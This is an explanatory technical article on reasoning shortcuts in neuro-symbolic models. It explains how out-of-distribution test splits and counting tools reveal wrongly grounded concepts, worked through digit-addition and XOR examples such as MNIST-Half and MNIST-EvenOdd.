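# Out-of-distribution test splits that expose wrongly grounded concepts in neuro-symbolic models

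## How can a model give right answers with wrong concepts, and why does an ordinary test miss it?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. A common design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, uses a neural network to extract a few concepts ("pedestrian", "red light") from a raw input such as a photograph, then infers a label from those concepts with rules that its designers supply. Much of the design's appeal is that people can read the concepts, check the rules and reuse the parts elsewhere.

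Grounding is the link between a concept's name and what in the input makes the concept fire. Training often fails to establish this link correctly, so a predictor can give the right label for every training example while its "red light" concept fires on pedestrians. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues named this kind of solution a reasoning shortcut in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023). A test set from the same source as the training data does not reveal the shortcut, but it sometimes shows up on an out-of-distribution split, a test set whose concept combinations, rules or task differ from those in training.

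### The parts of a neuro-symbolic predictor

Digit addition is the field's standard first example. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) trained a model on pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave it only the sum of each pair as the label. The concepts are the two digits, and the concept extractor is the neural network that maps each image to a digit. The knowledge (K) is the rule that the label equals the first digit plus the second. The inference layer (β) applies that rule to the predicted digits and returns a sum. The network's training signal came from the sum, passed back through the rule. Manhaeve and colleagues expected that other tasks involving digits could reuse the trained network, which works only if it maps each image to the digit shown.

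Systems differ in how they apply rules to uncertain concepts. DeepProbLog uses probabilistic logic, so the probability of a label is the total probability of all concept combinations that the rules link to it. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Training raises the degree to which the rules hold. The semantic loss, from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), is a penalty added to the ordinary training loss. It is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules.

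Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that despite these differences, all the approaches agree on which labels fit the rules once the extractor is certain of its concepts. If a shortcut's wrong but confident concepts satisfy the rules in one system, they therefore satisfy them in the others.

### One rule and three models that satisfy it

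The survey's running example is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images with labels for safe driving actions. The rule is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. These two yes-or-no concepts give four possible scenes. The table below writes each scene as a pair, pedestrian first and red light second, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. It compares the intended concepts with two wrong sets. In the first, the model swaps the two concepts. In the second, it predicts "red light" for either object and never predicts "pedestrian".

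| True scene | Correct label | Swapped concepts | Label | Merged concepts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | go |
| (0, 1) | stop | (1, 0) | stop | (0, 1) | stop |
| (1, 0) | stop | (0, 1) | stop | (0, 1) | stop |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 1) | stop | (0, 1) | stop |

The three label columns are identical. The word "or" makes the two concepts interchangeable, so swapping or merging them doesn't change any driving decision.

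A little notation makes this exact. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input. The concept map α takes g to the combination that the model predicts, and for a model with the intended concepts α is the identity, α(g) = g. The inference layer β takes a combination to its label. The training support is the set of combinations that occur in the training data. In the simplest case, where both α and β return one definite answer, the survey's definition comes to this. The map α is a reasoning shortcut if

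α is not the identity, and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training support.

In the table, β(α(g)) is the label in the swapped or merged column and β(g) is the correct label. Real extractors return probabilities, so a model can also blend several shortcuts. In systems based on probabilistic logic, every blend is a weighted mixture of definite maps like these two, if each input determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines its label.

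Which examples appear in training matters as much as the rule. If a digit-addition model sees only 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 in training, a network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. If training also includes 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8, only the correct reading gets every sum right, because 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly and the other digits follow from that. The ambiguity here came from missing data, whereas the driving table already contains all four scenes, so its ambiguity comes from the rule alone.

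The condition does not cover combinations outside the support. A model that is right on every training combination but wrong on a new one also meets the survey's definition, even though the cause may be an ordinary failure to generalise rather than a wrong idea of what a pedestrian is.

### Why more data, clean labels and correct rules do not help

A neuro-symbolic predictor trained only on labels is not guaranteed to learn the right concepts, whereas ordinary supervised learning eventually finds the right answer given enough clean data. Marconato and colleagues proved for DeepProbLog that a model reaches maximum likelihood, the best possible fit to the training labels, exactly when its predicted concepts satisfy the rules together with the correct label on every training example. The training objective places no other constraint on the concepts, so if β maps two combinations of concepts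 to the same label, a model can substitute one for the other without reducing the likelihood. The survey states the consequence as a non-identifiability result: even with infinite data and the true rules, more than one concept extractor attains the maximum, and the labels cannot distinguish the intended one from the others.

This is easy to check by hand for the driving rule. More frames from the same roads repeat the same four rows. Noiseless labels can't distinguish the three models, which already agree on those rows. The rule is correct, but it maps three different scenes to "stop".

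*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives an extreme case. The task is to predict whether the number of ones among three bits is odd (their parity). Each answer fits four of the eight possible bit patterns. Even when the training data contain all eight patterns without noise, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 concept maps fit them perfectly, and only one of those is the intended map.

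Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested whether training actually finds these wrong solutions. They used the parity task and digit addition, with every combination present in training. For each method they trained models until they had 30 with near-optimal likelihood, then counted how many had learned a shortcut. On parity, all of them had, whether the method was DeepProbLog, the semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks. On digit addition, the shares were 96.7%, 82.9% and 100% respectively. When they repeated the experiment with a factorised extractor, which processes each object in the input separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. The architecture can therefore remove shortcuts that the data leave in place, at least when training covers every combination and the input splits neatly into objects, as two digits side by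 side do but a street scene does not.

More recent evidence closely links trained models' errors to the rule used to compute the answer. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained models on arithmetic with digit images and found 94 cases in which the digits were wrong but the answer was right. All 94 were multiplications with the answer zero, where if one digit is zero, the other can be misread without changing the answer. When Xu altered the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all of these errors moved to 7. Random misreadings would also produce errors of this kind in the same place, because they don't change the answer there, but Xu estimated that they would account for 6.2 per training run, compared with the 9.4 observed.

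Breaking the tie requires something other than more labels of the same kind. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (September 2026) uses one labelled image per digit to do this.

 Without such an anchor, the paper notes, the wrong assignment is logically indistinguishable from the correct one.

### Why a held-out test inherits the problem

An ordinary test set is a random part of the same data that the developers set aside before training. Its images are new, but its concept combinations come from the training support. For every such combination, the shortcut condition guarantees β(α(g)) = β(g). The shortcut therefore gets the same label accuracy as the intended map, and a larger test set would not change this. The test does measure whether the extractor recognises in new images what it learned to recognise in the old ones, but a network can pass it by reliably detecting pedestrians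 and assigning them the concept "red light".

For some purposes this is harmless. The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues is explicit that where accurate, rule-abiding predictions are the only goal, shortcuts are not an issue. Compliance with the rules survives too, because systems such as DeepProbLog choose a label that is consistent with the concepts they predicted, whatever those concepts actually track. (The semantic loss offers no such guarantee at test time, with or without shortcuts, because it uses the rules only in training.)

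Wrong concepts do damage when someone relies on the concepts themselves. If the swapped model stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would be a red light that is not there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would really be about red lights, because those are what the swapped model's "pedestrian" concept tracks. The most dangerous case is reusing the same extractor in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights. The vehicle may drive on when people are in the road, because the extractor labels them as a red light.

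### Measuring the concepts directly

The error is easy to find when the true concepts are known, because they can be compared with the model's predictions. Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that are correct. Researchers more often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's detections of a concept that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's true occurrences that the model detects). F1 is high only when both are high. It suits rare concepts better than accuracy does, since a model that never predicts a rare concept is still right most of the time.

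Marconato and colleagues measured F1 for both labels and concepts, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one digit addition task, training included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A model can exchange even and odd digits in this task and still get every training sum right. Models trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3 on labels and 0.2 on concepts; Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3. All these models had factorised extractors, which protected against wrong concepts when the data was complete but failed to do so here.

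The same researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving images from BDD-OIA, where it scored 71.4 on labels and 39.4 on concepts. Training the extractor on concept labels and using DeepProbLog only for inference raised the concept score to 60.3 but lowered the label score to 64.8. Anyone choosing between the two models by label score would have picked the one with the worse concepts. Neither model fits the data close to perfectly, so the formal definition applies only loosely, and part of the concept error must come from the difficulty of reading street scenes. But for certain actions, DeepProbLog mapped all the true concept combinations to a single predicted one, which looks much more like the merged column of the table than like scattered mistakes.

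Such measurements need concept labels, which most projects lack. BDD-OIA is an exception, but each of its 16,082 training images has 21 concept labels, compared with four action labels, which adds up to about 338,000 separate concept judgements. Even so, Marconato and colleagues found the annotations poor for left turns, where many examples had the relevant concepts marked as absent. Large pretrained models could supply the labels with less work, but according to the survey, they get even basic concepts wrong. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) also describes concept supervision as seldom available. In practice, this is why a test that can catch wrong concepts from task labels alone would be useful.

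The shortcut condition constrains the model only on concept combinations in the training support, and only under the rules that β applied in training. A tester can therefore look for a shortcut by combining familiar concepts in ways that training left out, keeping the concepts but changing the rules that connect them to the label, or moving the extractor to a new task, such as multiplying digits instead of adding them.

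## When does a split expose a wrong grounding, and can this be checked before training?

One condition covers new combinations, new rules and new tasks alike. A test split consists of a set of concept combinations, S′, and the rules that determine the correct label, β′. The tester keeps the trained extractor, and with it the concept map α, but replaces the inference layer with β′. For an input whose true concepts are g, the correct label is β′(g) and the model's label is β′(α(g)). The split exposes the shortcut α exactly when

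β′(α(g)) ≠ β′(g) for some g in S′.

An item is exposing for α if its combination satisfies this inequality, and blind for α if the two labels agree. In an ordinary held-out test, β′ is the training rule β and every combination comes from the training support S, so every item is blind for every shortcut.

A single exposing combination satisfies the condition, but the test sample must also include it. If the combination makes up 1% of the population that the split samples, a sample of 300 items will not include it about 5% of the time. Even when the sample includes it, accuracy may drop only slightly. If an extractor follows one definite map and makes no other errors, its label accuracy on the split equals the share of blind items.

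When a system based on probabilistic logic blends several maps, the probability of the correct label on an item is the total weight of the maps that give that label. Suppose a model gives 60% of the weight to the intended map and 40% to a shortcut. On an item that exposes the shortcut, the correct label has a probability of 60% and still ranks first, so a tester will miss the problem unless they check the label probabilities as well as the top label.

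### A split exposes what training on it would remove

A split exposes exactly those shortcuts that would disappear if developers added it to the training data. To fit the enlarged data perfectly, a map must give the right labels on S under β and on S′ under β′. Every shortcut of the original task already gives the right labels on S, so it disappears exactly when it gives a wrong label somewhere on S′, which is the condition for exposure.

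This equivalence follows from the definitions. The nearest published result, by Marconato and colleagues, is about training. They show that when one extractor learns several tasks that use the same concepts, the optimal maps are those that satisfy the rules of every task.

Developers therefore have to choose between using a split to remove shortcuts and using it to detect them. Once they have trained on the split, it can't detect any shortcuts that remain.

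The equivalence also lets a tester judge a split before training any model, by comparing how many maps fit the training data with how many fit both the training data and the split.

### A worked example with two bits

The exclusive-or (XOR) task is small enough to check by hand. Each input is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose training covers all four pairs and a factorised extractor reads both images with the same network.

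Such a network can read the two symbols in four ways: correctly, swapped, both as 0 or both as 1. If it reads both as the same bit, every pair looks like a match, so it mislabels (0, 1) and (1, 0). The swap is the only shortcut, because it flips both bits of a pair, so matching pairs still match and differing pairs still differ.

Whether a test exposes the swap depends on details that have little to do with how hard the test looks:

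| Test task | Effect of the swap | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | The number of ones changes from m to 3 − m, so odd becomes even and even becomes odd | All |
| Parity of four bits | The number of ones changes from m to 4 − m, so odd stays odd and even stays even | None |
| AND of two bits | (0, 0) and (1, 1) trade places and get each other's labels; (0, 1) and (1, 0) also trade places, but both have the label 0 | 2 of 4 pairs |

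A model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets a perfect score on four-bit parity, even though each item has twice as many images as a training item. Collecting more four-bit items would not expose the error, because swapping all four bits leaves the parity unchanged in all sixteen combinations.

A joint extractor, which reads both images together, allows far more maps. It can send each of the four true pairs to any of the four predicted pairs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. A map fits the training data if it sends each pair to one with the same XOR. Two pairs have XOR 0 and two have XOR 1, so each true pair has two allowed predictions and 2⁴ = 16 maps fit. One is the intended map and the other 15 are shortcuts.

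The AND test exposes 12 of the 15 shortcuts. It separates (0, 0) from (1, 1), so a map that passes must read both pairs correctly. But (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same AND as well as the same XOR, so each still has two acceptable readings. That leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps, which are the correct one and three shortcuts: one exchanges (0, 1) and (1, 0), one reads both as (0, 1), and one reads both as (1, 0). To expose these, the tester needs a rule that treats the two positions differently, such as "If the first bit is 1, so is the second", which is false only for (1, 0).

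So the AND split exposes every shortcut of the factorised extractor but only 12 of the joint extractor's 15. The shortcuts a split can expose depend on the architecture as well as the test items.

### How many maps fit the training data?

Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for this count. They assume that each input determines its concepts and that each combination of concepts determines its label. Let 𝒜 be the set of all definite concept maps that the extractor can represent. The number of optimal maps is the number of α in 𝒜 for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S. The intended map is one of them, so the number of shortcuts is one less.

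In the formula, the count depends on the rules through β, the training data through S and the architecture through 𝒜. It also depends on the loss, because the formula assumes that training rewards only correct labels, and an extra term can rule out more maps. For example, a reconstruction penalty requires the model to rebuild the input image from its concepts and a separate description of style, such as handwriting. The penalty excludes any map that merges two combinations, because such a map loses the information needed to tell their images apart. For XOR with a joint extractor, this would reduce the 16 optimal maps to 2! × 2! = 4, if training actually minimised the penalty.

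For a joint extractor without such extras, the count reduces to a product, because the extractor can choose its reading of each combination independently. Let E(g) be the set of combinations that have the same label as g, and let C be the set of all combinations. Each combination seen in training contributes a factor |E(g)|. Each unseen one contributes |C|, since the training data do not constrain it at all. With full XOR data the product is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If (1, 0) never appears in training, it is 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32. (The closed form in the appendix of Bortolotti and colleagues raises each |E(g)| to the power |E(g)|. For XOR this gives 256, the number of all possible maps, including those that get training labels wrong.)

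The architecture can change the count by several orders of magnitude. The next table applies the general formula to two three-bit tasks, AND and XOR (parity), with all eight combinations in the training data.

| What the extractor can do | Possible maps | Optimal for AND | Optimal for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send any combination to any other | 16,777,216 | 823,543 | 65,536 |
| Reorder the bits and reinterpret each one separately | 384 | 6 | 24 |
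| Read each position with its own network | 64 | 1 | 4 |
| Read all positions with one shared network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Which of the two tasks is more ambiguous also depends on the architecture. With a joint extractor, AND has more than twelve times as many optimal maps as XOR, because seven of its eight combinations share the label 0. When the extractor must interpret each bit separately, XOR is more ambiguous. The last row fits the parity experiment described earlier, in which factorised extractors learned no shortcuts.

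A count above one means that shortcuts exist, but it does not give the chance that training will find one. Bortolotti and colleagues provide some evidence on that. They trained DeepProbLog on the XOR of four bits, with a separate network for each position. A map fits this task if it swaps 0 and 1 in an even number of positions, which allows eight maps. Over five runs, label accuracy averaged 0.99 and concept accuracy 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.06. They conclude that training has no built-in preference for the intended solution. Each run probably swapped two positions, as six of the eight maps do, because a run with concept accuracy of 1 (no swaps) or 0 (four swaps) would have made the spread much wider.

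### Counting with countrss

Bigger tasks require software to count the optimal maps. The rsbench benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues includes a program, countrss, that counts them from the rules and the training combinations, without training a model. It works in four steps.

1. It represents a concept map as a matrix of zeros and ones. An entry is 1 if the map sends a particular true value to a particular predicted value. Three bits have six values in total (two for each bit), so the matrix is 6 × 6.
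2. It adds logical constraints that make the matrix a valid map. Each true value must go to exactly one predicted value, although several true values may go to the same one. A smaller matrix records which true concept feeds which predicted concept, and constraints on it describe the architecture.
3. For each combination in the training support, it multiplies the matrix by the true combination to get the predicted combination. It then requires that the rules give the correct label for this prediction.
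4. It joins all these constraints into one logical formula and passes the formula to a model counter, a program that counts the ways of making a formula true. Each way is one optimal map.

The count can be exact or, for more complex tasks, approximate. Users can add constraints, for example to represent concept labels they already have.

Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated the program on three-bit AND and XOR. With all eight combinations in training, it returned a count of 6 for AND and 24 for XOR. With a single training example, the count for XOR rose to 192. The count for AND rose to 48 if the example's label was positive and to 336 if it was negative.

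They describe these numbers as counts of shortcuts, but the solutions include the intended map, as a hand calculation shows. If each predicted bit is paired with a different true bit, there are 3! = 6 possible orders. If each predicted bit can also keep the true bit's value, flip it, always return 0 or always return 1, there are 4³ = 64 choices for the three bits. This gives 6 × 64 = 384 possible maps, the number in the second row of the table.

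With full data, AND forces each of the three bits to keep its value but doesn't depend on their order, so 3! = 6 maps fit. XOR also allows an even number of bits to be flipped. There are four ways to do this (flip none, or one of three pairs), so 3! × 4 = 24 maps fit. Both totals include the correct map, which keeps the order and all the values, so AND has 5 shortcuts and XOR has 23.

The same reasoning reproduces the results for a single example. The 384 maps divide equally among the eight possible predictions for that example, 48 for each. A positive AND label is consistent with one prediction, and therefore 48 maps, while a negative one is consistent with seven predictions, or 336 maps. An XOR label is consistent with four predictions, or 192 maps.

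### Is the intended map the only solution?

A tester often needs to know only whether exactly one grounding fits the training data. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) links this to whether a task can be learned. The analysis assumes that the network already sorts images correctly into groups, one for each symbol, so training only has to name the groups. Each group is then a variable, each possible name is a value, and each training example is a constraint. Enough data will bring the concept error as close to zero as desired if and only if exactly one naming satisfies all the constraints.

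He and Li also measure how much the solutions disagree. If d of the L groups have different names in different solutions, the average concept error of the learned solutions is at most d/L in the limit of unlimited data. For XOR, the names of both symbols differ between solutions, so d/L = 1. In addition modulo 9, the label is the remainder after dividing the sum by 9. The digits 0 and 9 leave the same remainder, so their names can be swapped and d/L = 2/10.

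Their results on combining tasks can guide the choice of a test. Addition modulo 2, 3 or 4 on its own leaves all ten digits in doubt, but modulo 3 and modulo 4 together leave a single solution. So if a model is trained on sums modulo 3, a test on sums modulo 4 that includes every pair of digits exposes every wrong naming. A test modulo 3 is much weaker for a model trained modulo 2, because eight of the ten digits remain in doubt. For example, 0 and 6 leave the same remainder when divided by 2 and by 3, so a model that swaps them passes.

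Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use Answer Set Programming to check whether the intended naming of a network's outputs is the only one that satisfies the task's constraints. In this form of logic programming, a solver lists every assignment that satisfies a set of rules. The check first generates all possible namings, usually requiring that no two outputs share a name. It rules out any that violate a task constraint and confirms that the intended naming is still allowed. It then excludes the intended naming and searches for others. Any naming the solver finds is a shortcut. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind the search covered.

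In the introductory example, a network has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which should receive the names 0 to 3. The names of n₀ and n₃ must add up to 3, and so must the names of n₁ and n₂. The solver finds eight one-to-one namings that satisfy both constraints, and seven of them are shortcuts.

A simpler test checks, for each pair of concepts, whether the model could have swapped them. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if swapping two names in a valid naming always makes it invalid. This property is necessary for a task to have no shortcuts, because the intended naming is the only valid one in such a task.

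The converse fails, because a task with three outputs can pass the pairwise check and still have shortcuts. Suppose the name of n₁ must be one more than that of n₀, and the name of n₂ one more than that of n₁, with counting wrapping around from 2 to 0. The intended naming (0, 1, 2) is valid, but so are the shortcuts (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping two names in any of these breaks a constraint. The shortcuts shift all three names at once, so checking only for pairs of confused concepts would miss them.

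Shifts and swaps are both symmetries of the rules, and Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, propose computing them directly. The rules can be written as a graph, and standard software for finding graph symmetries then yields the relabellings that leave every label unchanged. This method finds longer cycles as well as swaps, but only relabellings that can be undone. In the XOR task with a joint extractor, four of the 16 optimal maps can be undone. The other 12 merge different pairs, so a search for symmetries does not find them.

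No check can be fast on every task unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative naming is quick to verify and proves that shortcuts exist, but ruling out every alternative can take time exponential in the number of concepts. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. These are worst cases, and on the small tasks researchers usually study, the solver takes a fraction of a second.

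### Auditing a split

Either program can check a planned split. The tester first runs it with the training constraints and records how many maps fit. The tester then adds a constraint for each combination in the split, requiring the correct label under β′, and runs the program again. The drop in this count is the number of shortcuts the split exposes, and the second count minus one is the number it misses.

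In the example with four outputs, suppose the tester considers adding the new pair n₀ and n₁, whose correct sum is 1. This pair reduces the number of valid one-to-one namings from eight to two, so it exposes six of the seven shortcuts. The remaining shortcut swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and it would pass the new test because 1 + 0 is also 1. The solver prints this naming, so the tester can look for a pair for which it gives the wrong sum. One such pair is n₁ and n₃, whose correct sum is 4, while the shortcut gives 0 + 2 = 2. With both pairs in the split, only the intended naming is left.

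For large tasks, it is better to search for surviving shortcuts, which are unintended maps that fit both the training data and the split, than to subtract shortcut counts. Two approximate counts may differ by more than the number of shortcuts that the split removes, and a solver that stops at a fixed maximum may return the same count before and after the split is added. Finding one survivor proves that the split misses a shortcut. If a complete search finds none, the split exposes every shortcut within the space of maps that the tester specified.

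Testers who pay for each labelled item will want the smallest split that exposes every shortcut. Finding it is a version of the set-cover problem, in which each candidate item covers the shortcuts it exposes. Takemura and colleagues prove that a closely related problem, choosing the fewest constraints that leave only the intended map, is NP-hard. Each constraint fixes some outputs to their intended names. They also offer a simple procedure that repeatedly finds a surviving shortcut and adds a constraint to rule it out, though it does not guarantee the minimum. A tester can choose test items the same way.

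This procedure needed to fix only one or two outputs on each of four digit tasks, but on BDD-OIA it needed to fix all 21. On SDD-OIA, the synthetic version of BDD-OIA in rsbench, it had not finished after 100 rounds. This is hard to explain, because each round, as described, fixes a new output, so 21 rounds should always be enough.

### What the checks assume

The most important assumption is which maps the program searches. Takemura and colleagues call a task shortcut-free if it has no one-to-one shortcut. One of their digit tasks meets this definition, but it has two shortcuts when the network can read different digits as the same digit. In one, the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Trained networks do merge concepts, as DeepProbLog did on real driving images, so a tester should allow merges unless the training method rules them out. He and Li's analysis also excludes merges, because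 it assumes that different symbols always end up in different groups.

The programs also treat the extractor as a fixed map from true concepts to predicted ones. A real network may classify a clear 7 correctly and a sloppy one as a 1, and it may behave differently on test images than on training images. The audit predicts which labels a particular shortcut would produce, but a wrong label in the test can have other causes.

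To write the constraints, the tester must also know which concept combinations occur in the training data, and task labels alone do not show this. The combinations are known for synthetic data, where the generator chooses the concepts, but photographs need at least some concept labels. The check is still useful if the tester knows only some of the combinations. Leaving out constraints cannot rule out any maps, so if the intended map is the only solution for a partial list, it is also the only solution for the full data. If a partial list leaves many maps, the check is inconclusive.

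The largest published counts come from Takemura and colleagues, who ran their check on eight rsbench tasks in less than 0.6 seconds per run. But they stopped the solver at 10,000 solutions, and both driving tasks reached that limit even when only one-to-one maps were allowed. They also represented each driving task by eight scenes they wrote by hand, instead of the thousands of images in the datasets. Those eight scenes leave the 21 driving concepts almost entirely undetermined, but how many shortcuts the full datasets allow is still unknown.

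A tester also cannot list every case for such tasks. One rsbench puzzle about coloured shapes has 18 concepts with three possible values each, or about 387 million combinations. Takemura and colleagues reduced it to eight concepts before running their check. Bortolotti and colleagues report that countrss supports every task in their suite except BDD-OIA, which does not meet the program's technical assumptions.

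## What do unseen combinations of concepts reveal?

The simplest out-of-distribution split keeps the rules fixed and changes only which concepts occur together. A digit-addition model might train on 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, then be tested on 3 + 4. Since β′ = β, the split exposes a shortcut α when β(α(g)) ≠ β(g) for some unseen combination g in the test set.

Every concept must still appear in training. If the training images never included a 4, a wrong sum for 3 + 4 might show only that the network never had a chance to learn the digit 4. When each position in the input has its own network, every digit must also appear in every position in the training data.

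Testing on unseen combinations works best with a factorised extractor, which processes each digit separately. It classifies the 3 in 3 + 4 the same way as the 3 in 2 + 3, so an error that cancelled out in training can surface when the 3 is paired with a new digit. A joint extractor processes both digits together and may classify the same digit differently in different pairs. It can classify every training pair correctly and still fail on new ones, which is a failure to generalise and needs separate checks.

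### MNIST-Half: two shortcuts and eleven new pairs

A small dataset called MNIST-Half shows the recipe at work. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, restricted digit addition to the digits 0 to 4 and trained on only four sums:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

One network reads both images and must choose a digit from 0 to 4 for each. Here a₀ is its reading of a 0, a₁ is its reading of a 1, and so on. The first sum requires a₀ + a₀ = 0, so a₀ = 0. The second then requires a₁ = 1. The other two sums require only that a₂ + a₃ = 5 and a₂ + a₄ = 6, which leaves some freedom. If the network reads 2 as 2 + t, it must read 3 as 3 − t and 4 as 4 − t. No reading can exceed 4, so t can't be negative (4 would be read as 5 or more) or greater than 2 (2 would be read as 5 or more).

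That leaves three maps. With t = 0 the network reads every digit correctly. With t = 1 it reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and with t = 2 it reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Both shortcuts merge two digits (2 and 4 in the first, 1 and 3 in the second), so a search limited to one-to-one maps would miss them. The network here can output only five digits. If it could output any digit from 0 to 9, there would be six maps instead of three.

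Five digits form 15 unordered pairs, and training uses four of them. The table lists the other 11, with the sum each shortcut would produce.

| Unseen pair | Correct sum | Sum if 2, 3, 4 become 3, 2, 3 | Sum if 2, 3, 4 become 4, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 + 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 + 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
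| 2 + 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 + 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 + 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Ten of the 11 pairs expose both shortcuts. The exception is 1 + 1, which is as new to the model as the others, but both shortcuts map the digit 1 to the correct value. A model could therefore answer every 1 + 1 item correctly and still misread three of the five digits.

### Do trained models fail as the shortcuts predict?

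MNIST-Half has 2,940 training examples, 840 validation examples, 420 in an ordinary test set and 1,080 in the out-of-distribution set. These sizes fit a design in which 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 count as different pairs and every pair has the same number of items. That would give seven training pairs and 18 unseen ones, with exactly 60 items per pair in both test sets. If so, 1 + 1 accounts for 60 of the 1,080 out-of-distribution items, and a model that followed either shortcut exactly would get only those items right, scoring 5.6%.

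Marconato and colleagues trained models on this task with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. All three reached at least 90% label accuracy on the ordinary test but barely above zero on the unseen pairs.

The reported concept accuracies are also consistent with these shortcuts. Under either shortcut, the network reads 0 and 1 correctly and every other digit incorrectly. Those two digits make up 6 of every 14 in the ordinary test (42.9%) and 14 of every 36 in the out-of-distribution test (38.9%), close to the reported accuracies of about 43% and about 40%. The extractors therefore seem to have read digits in much the same way in both tests, and the difference was whether their errors cancelled out.

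The models were also confident in their wrong sums, so a tester who looked only for low confidence would have missed the problem. Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0 (no gap) to 1. The error for the labels was 0.01 or 0.02 on the ordinary test and between 0.92 and 0.95 on the unseen pairs.

The two shortcuts produce the same accuracy but different wrong answers. A model that gives 6 for 2 + 2 is reading 2 as 3, while one that gives 8 is reading it as 4. It is therefore worth recording the predicted sums as well as the accuracy, to identify which shortcut a model has learned.

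The low score is weaker evidence of wrong concepts for the semantic loss, which uses the rules only in training. Its label came from a small trained network that had seen only the labels 0, 1, 5 and 6 in training. Nine of the 11 unseen pairs have a different sum, so this network would probably have failed on them even if it had been given the correct digits. The same objection applies to any ordinary neural network used as a baseline on such a split. It doesn't apply to DeepProbLog, because its inference layer can add any two digits, whether or not their sum occurred in training.

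### MNIST-EvenOdd: four new pairs that expose nothing

MNIST-EvenOdd is the addition task mentioned earlier in which training never mixes even and odd digits. Its eight training sums cover all ten digits:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

The sums of even digits are linked by shared digits, so the reading of one digit determines the rest. If the network reads 0 as t, it must read 6 as 6 − t to keep the first sum correct, and then 4 as 4 + t, 8 as 8 − t and 2 as 2 + t. The odd digits follow the same pattern with a separate shift s, which raises 1 and 3 and lowers 5, 7 and 9.

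Each reading must be a digit from 0 to 9, which limits t and s to whole numbers from 0 to 5. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 maps that fit the training data, of which 35 are shortcuts. (Marconato and colleagues put the number of shortcuts at 49, which does not follow from these eight sums.)

Because the shifts go in opposite directions, they can cancel in new pairs just as they did in training. For 0 + 8, the network reads t and 8 − t, so the sum is 8 whatever t is. The same happens with 2 + 6, 1 + 7 and 3 + 5. All 35 shortcuts give the correct sum for these four pairs, even though none of the pairs occurs in training.

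Pairs of one even and one odd digit are better at exposing the shortcut, but they don't always do so. In 0 + 5, the network reads 0 as t and 5 as 5 − s, so the error in the sum is t − s, which is zero if the two shifts are equal. The number of blind items therefore depends on the shortcut. The next table gives this number among the 84 unseen pairs, with the two orders of a pair again counted separately.

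| Shifts | Number of shortcuts | Blind pairs out of 84 | Expected label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 0, and different | 20 | 8 | 9.5% |
| One is 0, the other is not | 10 | 21 | 25.0% |
| Both above 0, and equal | 5 | 34 | 40.5% |

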